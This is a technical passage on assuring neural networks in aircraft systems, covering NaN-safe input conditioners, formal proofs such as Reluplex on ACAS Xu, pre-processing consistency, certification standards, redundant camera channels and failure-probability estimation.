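"Not a number", or NaN, is a special value that computers store as the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number is false. This makes two apparently equivalent checks behave differently:

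- Reject if *x* < −15 or *x* > 55. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the program does not reject it.
- Accept if *x* ≥ −15 and *x* ≤ 55. Both comparisons are again false, so the program does not accept it.

The second version is safe, and an explicit test for NaN makes the intention clear to the next programmer.

If a NaN reaches a neural network, the result depends on how the network is coded. Each neuron in the first layer adds up all the weighted inputs, so one NaN turns every sum into NaN. If the ReLU function that comes next is written as "if the sum is above zero, keep it; otherwise output zero", every neuron in that layer outputs zero. The network then computes the same plausible charge whatever the battery's voltage.

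Another programmer could write "if the sum is below zero, output zero; otherwise keep it". Because that comparison is false when the sum is NaN, this version passes NaN on, and the charge estimate becomes NaN. The monitor requests a recharge if the estimate is 30 percent or less, but this comparison is also false, so it never requests one. Two programs with identical weights can therefore fail in different ways, and a test on the training computer may not reveal what the flight computer will do.

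Clamping can also hide the problem. The maximum function in the standard C library returns the other number if one of its two inputs is NaN. A program that uses it to raise low temperatures to −15 °C would therefore turn a missing temperature into −15 °C.

A conditioner can produce NaN itself. If it divides the change in temperature by the time between two messages to get a rate, a duplicate message gives zero divided by zero. A check that rejects only rates above a limit would then accept the reading. The specification above avoids this by comparing temperatures without dividing.

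Some compiler settings allow the compiler to assume that NaN never occurs, so it may delete the code that checks for NaN. Testers therefore have to run the NaN cases on flight software compiled with the same settings as the version that the aircraft will use.

### Proof over the accepted set

A conditioner can make it possible to prove something about the network behind it. Let *C* be a set of inputs, *N*(*x*) the network's output for input *x*, and *P* a property that the output should have. The proof has two parts:

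- The conditioner passes *x* to the network only if *x* ∈ *C*.
- For every *x* ∈ *C*, *N*(*x*) satisfies *P*.

Together, they establish *P* for every output the network produces in use. Without the conditioner, engineers would have to prove *P* for every possible input, and many useful properties don't hold for all inputs. For example, a ReLU network's output can often grow without limit as its inputs grow.

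Take a tiny network with two inputs, which might be the battery and load voltages rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. If the conditioner enforces only the ranges, the property is false, because the inputs (1, 0) give *y* = 2. If it also enforces an agreement check, |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ≤ 0.2, then *h*₂ is at most 0.2. Since neither input exceeds 1, *h*₁ is at most 1. So *y* cannot exceed 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the property holds for every accepted input.

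Carrying limits through the network this way, called interval arithmetic, is quick but overestimates the output range. The highest possible value of *y* here is actually 1.2, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot reach their maximums at the same time. More exact programs consider two cases for each ReLU neuron, depending on whether its sum is positive. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Tight input limits help because many neurons then stay in one case throughout *C*, and the program can skip the other.

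### A proof for collision-avoidance networks

One well-known proof concerns early neural-network versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford University examined 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

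The property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed) when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The team expressed this situation as limits on the five inputs.

| Input | Limits in the proof | Networks' full range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction to the other aircraft | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −π to π |
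| Its heading relative to one's own | 3.10 to π radians | −π to π |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| Its speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The Reluplex program proved the property for all 42 networks the team applied it to. Testing could not have proved it, because the limits allow infinitely many combinations of inputs.

The situation defines the lower limits on speed, but the upper limits of 1,200 feet per second are where the networks' range ends. The proof does not cover the advice given to an aircraft flying at 1,250 feet per second. A conditioner that rejects speeds above 1,200 ensures that the system never relies on the networks at those speeds.

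The proof covers about one 40-millionth of the input space by volume. It also rules out only one kind of bad advice, so a network could satisfy the property and still recommend a turn in the wrong direction.

The proof also does not cover errors that occur before the data reach the network. Suppose another aircraft is 3 degrees (0.052 radians) to one side, and an upstream program mistakenly sends 3 instead of 0.052. A range check would accept 3 because the permitted range is −π to π. But 3 radians is about 172 degrees, so the network would compute advice for an aircraft almost directly behind.

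Rounding creates a smaller gap. The proof treats the network as an exact mathematical function, but a flight computer rounds every result. The Reluplex program also used rounded arithmetic, so there is a slight chance that the proof contains an error. The conditioner's limits are slightly inexact too, because single-precision numbers near 55 are about 0.000004 apart. A computer therefore stores 55.000001 as 55 and accepts it. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property over a set slightly larger than *C*.

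The main obstacle to a similar proof for the runway network is probably stating what to prove rather than the network's size, since it has only 32 hidden neurons. Limits of 0 to 1 on each of its 128 pixel values would admit every meaningless picture, and nobody has a formula for the set of usable runway pictures or for the correct position in each one. If a learned detector defined the accepted set, the program would have to analyse both networks together.

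### Identical pre-processing at every stage

Tests and proofs about the runway network are valid in flight only if the camera unit simplifies each picture exactly as the developers did.

A small difference can matter in the step that converts colours to grey. Two common methods are to take the plain average of red, green and blue, or to give green more weight because human eyes are more sensitive to it. Both give the same result for white paint and grey asphalt. But for grass with colour values of 60, 120 and 40 out of 255, the plain average is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the usual weighted average is 0.36.

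The final step fixes the average at 0.5, which spreads the difference to the rest of the picture. If grass fills half the picture, the change of method lowers every asphalt and paint value by about 0.04. The picture would look normal to a person, but the network would receive numbers that differ from those in its tests. Any conditioner limits that engineers had set from the development images would also be slightly wrong.

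*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes a camera system for detecting drones where the effect could be larger. Its training images were squares of 640 by 640 pixels, cut from pictures 1,920 pixels wide without changing the scale. In use, the design divides each picture into tiles to avoid shrinking it. If a programmer instead resized the whole picture to a width of 640 pixels, a drone 45 pixels wide would shrink to 15.

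Paul and colleagues (2026) assigned pre-processing to the upstream component. This encourages consistency but does not guarantee it, because developers could still train the network on images processed by a different program meant to do the same thing. The safest approach is to run the camera unit's own software on the development and qualification images. If that is impractical, testers can store several hundred raw pictures with their correct 128 values and require the flight software to reproduce those values.

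Belcaid and colleagues instead put pre-processing in the same unit as the network. One team can then test the whole chain from raw picture to output, which makes a mismatch easier to find. But the unit becomes larger and needs a description of acceptable raw pictures as well as processed ones.

### From the trained network to the flight computer

The network also changes form before it flies. For the battery monitor, Paul and colleagues trained the networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning program, and saved them in ONNX, a format for moving networks between programs. They then loaded the networks into Simulink, an engineering design program, which generated C code. They ran preliminary tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Each conversion could alter the results slightly, or badly if two programs handle an operation differently.

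Agogino and colleagues therefore list evidence of performance during development, after training, and after conversion to executable form. In 2026, Paul and colleagues reduced these three stages to two, the finished network and the version on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

Repeating every test on the flight version can be expensive. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, offer an alternative. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer, *f*₁(*x*) the trained network's output and *f*₂(*x*) the flight version's output. For any input,

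|*f*(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*₁(*x*)| + |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)|

Suppose the requirement allows the charge estimate an error of at most 3 percentage points, and the trained network's largest error in testing is 2.4 points. The flight version will meet the requirement on the same test data if its output never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.6 points. If the trained network's largest error is already 3 points, this method requires the flight version to reproduce its output exactly.

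Valot and colleagues give similar error budgets for other measures, but their budget for mean squared error can be too small. If the flight version may differ by up to *ε*, they allow an increase of *ε*² + 2*ε*|*b*|, where *b* is the trained network's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. For example, if two test inputs have errors of 1 and −1, *b* is zero and the mean squared error is 1. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum increase of 0.01, but conversion could change the errors to 1.1 and −1.1, which would raise the mean squared error by 0.21. Replacing |*b*| with the mean absolute error gives a correct limit.

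They also define four levels of detail for describing a network to the engineers who implement it:

| Level | What the description adds | Example of a difference it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas | A missing layer |
| 1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit | Adding 1 to 127 in an 8-bit format that ends at 127 |
| 2 | The order of every operation | 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, which gives 0 or 1 in single precision, depending on the order |
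| 3 | The use of the processor, including rounding | Multiplying and adding in one step instead of two |

At level 3, the two versions produce identical results. Lower levels leave larger differences but take less effort to achieve. Valot and colleagues tested several industrial networks and found that flight versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer.

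The method compares the two versions only on the test data, and the difference could be larger for some of the many other inputs a conditioner will accept. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding test inputs near the edges of the accepted set. They should also compare the conditioner's decisions on both computers, since a tiny rounding difference near a limit can turn an acceptance into a rejection.

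### The main standards and their status

No single document covers both the conditioner and the network in every industry. The most relevant documents differ in legal force and in the systems they cover.

| Document | Status | Machine learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Published in 2011 and accepted by the FAA and EASA | No specific method |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Up to level C |
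| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance from March 2024, with formal rules in preparation | Up to level C at first |
| FAA roadmap, version I | Strategy from 2024, not a regulation | No fixed limit, but lower risks first |
| European space handbook | Guidance from November 2024 | All but the highest criticality category |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Road vehicles |

DO-178C already covers rule-based conditioners and conventional pre-processing software. It requires developers to trace the code to requirements and to test abnormal inputs, but it does not specify how to choose limits that suit a neural network.

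ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to fill such gaps. Belcaid and colleagues expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025, but the date has slipped. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft treats one or more trained models and the data processing they need as a single "machine learning constituent". This resembles the learned software component in the FAA-sponsored reports, except that it includes pre-processing. The first issue covers only models that are trained on examples labelled with correct answers and that do not change in service. It also leaves out information security, so it offers no method for showing that a conditioner can withstand deliberate attack.

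Belcaid and colleagues, who followed an early draft, give an example of input limits for a camera. At system level, the intruder must be a drone between 0.5 and 1 metre across, and the time must be between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. At image level, average brightness must stay within a set range, and the main patterns must repeat over more than 20 pixels. A conditioner could check both image-level limits before the network runs. It could not easily check another, the size of the drone in the image, because that requires finding the drone, which is what the network is there to do.

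They also require drones to be spread evenly across the picture, a condition that applies to the whole dataset, not to any single image. In their original data, 70 percent of the objects were in a narrow central area. They corrected this by cropping new images with the drones in different places.

Belcaid and colleagues specify that 95 percent of objects have a size between 20 and 100 "px²", which normally means an area in pixels. But when they check the data, they treat the upper limit as 100 by 100 pixels, an area of 10,000. A programmer who took the written unit literally would set the upper limit a hundred times too low.

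EASA has published more detailed guidance than the FAA. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers must demonstrate stable behaviour in adverse and off-nominal conditions, record data to monitor the system in service, and show that converting the trained network for the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour. If the flight computer changes, they must analyse again which evidence still holds. In November 2025, EASA opened a public consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, as part of a rulemaking task that also responds to the European Union's AI Act.

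The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, developers use existing aviation requirements except where these prove inadequate. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. If a network adapts, the conditioner limits that engineers matched to it might no longer suit it.

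In meetings with industry, the FAA has defined a model's unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside the operational design domain. A conditioner that blocked all such inputs would prevent unintended behaviour in this sense, but the network could still be wrong inside the domain. The FAA also expects the development data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs. Checking the battery monitor against this expectation would expose its main weakness, which is that its permitted temperature range is much wider than its data appear to cover.

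One neural network has gone through the FAA's case-by-case process. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules.

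In spaceflight, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends placing the learned function inside a "safety cage" of other software that keeps the system away from dangerous states. The handbook supports the standards of ECSS, a joint effort by European space agencies and industry, but adds no binding requirements. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing safety standards to AI, including the standard on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard.

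Paul and colleagues assumed level A, the highest level, for the runway system. Neither the planned first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 nor the applications that EASA will initially accept extend to that level. A manufacturer could verify a rule-based conditioner to level A under DO-178C today, but would still have no agreed way to approve the network that receives its output.

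## Which errors pass the conditioner, and what contains them?

Even a perfect input conditioner would let some errors through, because a network can compute a wrong answer from a good input. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller steered using those estimates. On one stretch of runway in the morning, the network mistook a runway marking for the centre line, and the aircraft left the runway. The marking belonged there, so there was nothing wrong with the image for a conditioner to detect.

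Paul and colleagues count a network's wrong answer on a new input as a failure condition, even though nobody expects a network to be right about every new input. The learned component usually cannot detect the error because it has nothing to compare its answer with, so another part of the aircraft has to contain it.

### From one network to the whole aircraft

The hypothetical runway system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own input filter (the 2026 name for the conditioner) and network. The flight management system combines the three results with other sensor data and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues consider one version in which a pilot can override the autopilot and one with no human involved, and assume level A for both.

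Their safety assessment gives six examples of failure conditions at three levels.

| Level | Wrong output | Missing output |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Noise or distortion that was not in the training data causes a wrong answer | The filter blocks an out-of-distribution image, so the network produces nothing |
| Three channels together | Hazardously misleading correction data | Loss of correction data |
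| Aircraft | Incorrect steering | Loss of steering |

In each column, a failure at one level can cause the failure below it. A filter that blocks a bad image prevents a possible wrong output but causes a missing one. With two other channels working, one missing output should do little harm. If all three filters block their images, the aircraft has no steering data from its cameras. Paul and colleagues rate this loss as catastrophic, the same as misleading data from the three channels together.

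It is still often better for the flight management system to receive no value than a wrong one, because it can detect a missing value immediately, while a wrong one may look normal. But an aircraft that has just touched down needs steering within seconds, so it also needs another source of position data or a pilot ready to take over.

### Why the authors revised premise C2

Premise C2 of the 2023 safety argument was that the component's own requirements mitigate every failure in its safety assessment. The runway system showed why this was too narrow. If it had only one camera and the network computed a wrong heading from a normal picture, the filter could not prevent the error, and a requirement that the network always be right would be impossible to meet.

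Paul and colleagues therefore used three channels so that the flight management system could compare the channels' results. They also revised C2 so that requirements on the downstream component could count as mitigation.

The new premise is more realistic, but it makes the safety of the learned component depend on software outside it, which other engineers have to verify.

The published requirements cover only part of C2. One requires altered images in the training data, which should reduce wrong outputs. Another specifies what the flight management system must do when the channels disagree. None covers the loss of data when all three filters block their images. Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as examples, so a real project would have to add the missing ones.

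### Ten cycles of disagreement

In the example requirement, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. The table applies this rule to an aircraft that is exactly on the centre line, so the correct distance is 0 metres.

| Reported distances (m) | Announcement required? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 4 | No | A majority vote would ignore the wrong channel |
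| 0, 4 and 4.1 | No | A majority vote would follow the two wrong channels |
| 4, 4 and 4.1 | No | Comparison cannot reveal the error |
| 0, 4 and −3 | After 10 cycles | No majority in the meantime |
| 0, 4 and no value | Unclear | One channel is wrong, but the system cannot tell which |
| 4 and two missing values | Unclear | Nothing to compare the value with |
| Three missing values | Unclear | No data for steering |

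Two channels that agree on a wrong value are especially dangerous because they can outvote the correct one. A filter can also weaken the comparison by rejecting a correct value. With three values, the system can identify a single wrong channel. If the filter withholds one of the two correct values, the system is left with one right value and one wrong one, and comparing them doesn't show which is wrong.

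The requirement does not define "disagree". Suppose the system treats values within 3 metres of each other as agreeing, and the channels report 0, 2 and 4 metres. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree. The rule also needs separate limits for distance and angle.

Requiring consecutive cycles creates another weakness, because one accidental agreement restarts the count. Suppose three faulty channels produce unrelated values, and two happen to agree in 10 percent of cycles. The average wait for 10 disagreements in a row is then 19 cycles, and it rises to 115 if two agree in 30 percent of cycles. A rule based on 10 disagreements in any 15 cycles, for example, would be less sensitive to chance agreements.

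The length of a cycle also affects how far the aircraft drifts before the announcement. The simulated camera behind the public image set took one picture a second, so 10 cycles would last 10 seconds. An aircraft rolling at 35 metres a second with a heading error of 1 degree drifts sideways by about 0.6 metres a second, or 6 metres in that time. Boeing required a similar taxiing system to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The drifting aircraft would exceed that limit after 2.5 seconds. At 30 cycles a second, it would drift only 20 centimetres before the announcement.

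A warning also has to lead to some action. Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Nobody in the cockpit might then be able to respond to a warning, so the requirement would also have to specify a fallback.

### What a 1 percent false rejection rate means for three channels

Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of good frames. If the three filters make these errors independently, the chance of losing all three images at once is

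0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million frames. At 30 frames a second, that is about once in nine hours on the runway. But if fog or darkness causes all the errors and affects every camera alike, the three filters will block their images together, up to once in 100 frames. (If the operational design domain excludes fog, these rejections are correct, but the aircraft loses its data all the same.)

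Most systems would be somewhere in between. Let *q* be the false rejection rate and *β* the share of rejections that come from a cause affecting all three channels. The chance of a total loss is then roughly

*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]³

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this is about one in a thousand. Nearly all the total losses come from shared causes, even though these account for only a tenth of each filter's false rejections, so a fourth camera would make almost no difference.

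The two kinds of loss also differ in duration. A random rejection lasts one frame, and the flight management system could easily bridge the gap with its previous estimate, but fog can last for the whole landing. The same 1 percent rate could therefore mean that one frame in a hundred is missing, or that one landing in a hundred has no images.

Shared causes also affect how strict each filter should be. The next table compares two settings using invented error rates. It assumes that every missed image produces a wrong output and that all wrong outputs agree, so two are enough to win a vote.

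| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good images blocked, per channel | 0.1% | 5% |
| Off-nominal images missed, per channel | 20% | 2% |
| All three good images blocked, independent errors | 1 in a billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| All three good images blocked, fully shared errors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Two or more off-nominal images missed, independent errors | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| Two or more off-nominal images missed, fully shared errors | 20% | 2% |

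If errors are independent, the strict filter makes a misleading majority almost 90 times less likely and still rarely blocks all three images. If errors are fully shared, it makes a misleading majority only ten times less likely and blocks all three images in one good frame out of 20. That would be tolerable only if the aircraft could steer safely without the cameras. The right threshold for one filter therefore depends on the other channels and the fallback, so engineers cannot choose it by testing the filter alone.

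### From frames to flight hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To compare an error rate per frame with that target, engineers need to know how many frames the system processes in a flight, how long errors last, and how many wrong frames it takes to cause an accident.

Suppose a two-hour flight ends with 30 seconds on the runway, or 900 frames at 30 frames a second. The target then allows a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. The tolerable share of wrong frames depends on the assumptions.

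| Assumption | Tolerable share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| Any wrong frame causes an accident, and errors are independent | About 2 in a trillion |
| An error lasts for the whole landing and causes an accident | 2 in a billion |
| Ten wrong frames in a row cause an accident, and errors are independent | About 7 in 100 |

The last figure is far too optimistic because successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misreads a marking in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The first figure is probably too strict, since one wrong frame moves the aircraft very little. The error rate per frame alone therefore doesn't show whether the system meets its target.

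A better approach is to model the network and the aircraft together. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for a simulated aircraft following a centre line. It puts the network's error rates into a probabilistic model of the whole system, with and without a run-time check on the network. With the check, the system aborts after a set number of consecutive failures, and the model gives the probability of an abort. A designer could use such a model to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of continuing with bad data. The results would be too optimistic if the model treated repeated errors as independent.

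### How often do redundant networks fail together?

Engineers have known for decades that redundancy is less effective when failures are related. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions of a program can fail together. Using different versions can still reduce failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that, in experiments with conventional software, using two different versions reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Comparing the versions' outputs can reveal an error when their wrong answers differ, but not when they are identical.

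Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation between the errors of neural networks. A correlation *ρ* of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that two networks always fail on the same inputs. If each network fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

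*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose each network fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on the same input once in a million, but with a correlation of 0.25, both fail about once in 4,000. That is only four times less often than the first network fails.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 when they had the same training data and 0.58 when they had separate data. Using different network designs barely changed the correlation. With separate data, each network was wrong on about 10.4 percent of images. At a correlation of 0.58, both would be wrong on about 6.5 percent of images, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. Correlations were slightly higher for small photographs.

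Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes. A strong version of this training reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but it also lowered average accuracy on the letters from over 91 percent to about 72 percent. The lower correlation is of little use when the networks fail that much more often.

Giving the networks different views worked better. When five networks each received the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Even so, all five were wrong on about 3 percent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent.

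Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested a more realistic arrangement in a driving simulator. They mounted cameras 30 centimetres apart on a car and ran the same object-detection program on each view. With one camera, the program made at least one error in 31 percent of frames. With three cameras, all three views contained an error in 27 percent of frames. A frame counts as wrong even if the program misses only one object. Counted by object, the share of errors common to all views fell from 19 to 13 percent.

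Three different detection programs using one camera did better, sharing about 7 percent of their errors. Similar programs helped less than dissimilar ones. Two versions of the YOLO detector shared errors on 15.6 percent of objects, while one of those versions and a detector of a different design shared errors on 7.8 percent. As Nagao and Machida point out, no voting rule can correct an error that every channel makes.

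The two studies seem to disagree about whether different views or different designs help more. This is probably because the digits were rotated by large angles, whereas cameras 30 centimetres apart record almost the same scene. The driving test may also understate the benefit of extra cameras, because the researchers judged every view against the objects' positions in the centre camera's image.

The runway cameras would be further apart, but they would all record the same markings in the same weather. They should protect well against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but much less against fog or a misleading marking. Using different networks could help, especially if developers train them on different data. The public images all come from a camera on the right wing, so developers would need new images for the other two positions anyway. If they collected these on the same simulated runway,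 all three networks could have the same gaps.

It is also hard to show that errors are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many tests it would take to show that the correlation between two channels is low enough. Even in the best case, the number is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable failure probability of the whole system. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion test inputs, about as many as it would take to test the whole system directly. Redundancy can make a system safer, but it does not remove the need for this evidence.

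### Estimating a network's probability of failure

Safety engineers normally calculate the risk of a system from the failure rates of its parts. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to give neural networks failure probabilities like those of traditional sensors. Engineers need these figures to specify, for example, how many channels the downstream component needs and how long it may wait before reacting.

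Simulation can provide rough estimates. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a set of verification tools, includes a test of a taxiing network. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line, pointing 10 degrees away from the runway's direction, and has to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres. The researchers added random noise to every pixel and required a success probability of 90 percent. Their method needed 381 samples, which matches the standard formula

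*n* = ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

where *ε* = 0.1 is the margin of error and *β* = 0.001 is the chance that the estimate is off by more than that. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples. A margin of 10⁻⁹ would require about 4 × 10¹⁸, so this method is useful for finding common failures but not for demonstrating extremely rare ones.

A more efficient method concentrates on the conditions in which the network starts to fail. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, applied it to a network that finds the runway during an approach. An algorithm chose combinations of distance and descent angle, tested the network on them, and used the results to estimate the boundary between success and failure. It then weighted each condition by how often aircraft would encounter it, so a failure at an unusual angle adds less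 to the total than one on a normal approach.

Durand and colleagues could accept a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which is much less demanding than the target for a catastrophic failure, because the network is only one part of their landing system. Other software tracks the runway between frames and checks whether its corners form a possible shape, whether it is the expected runway, and whether the estimated position has jumped. The aircraft can also compare the result with satellite navigation and radio landing aids. These checks can catch a wrong answer to a normal image, and some of them use information that does not come from the camera.

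The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the target. The researchers had deliberately stopped the algorithm after 33 rounds to illustrate what a developer could do about a poor result. The developer could improve the network, or use it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well enough to meet the target. An input conditioner could enforce that limit using satellite navigation, which would exclude conditions in which the network had measurably failed. But the illustration varied only distance and descent angle, so developers would have to add misleading markings and a low sun to the test for the estimate to account for them.
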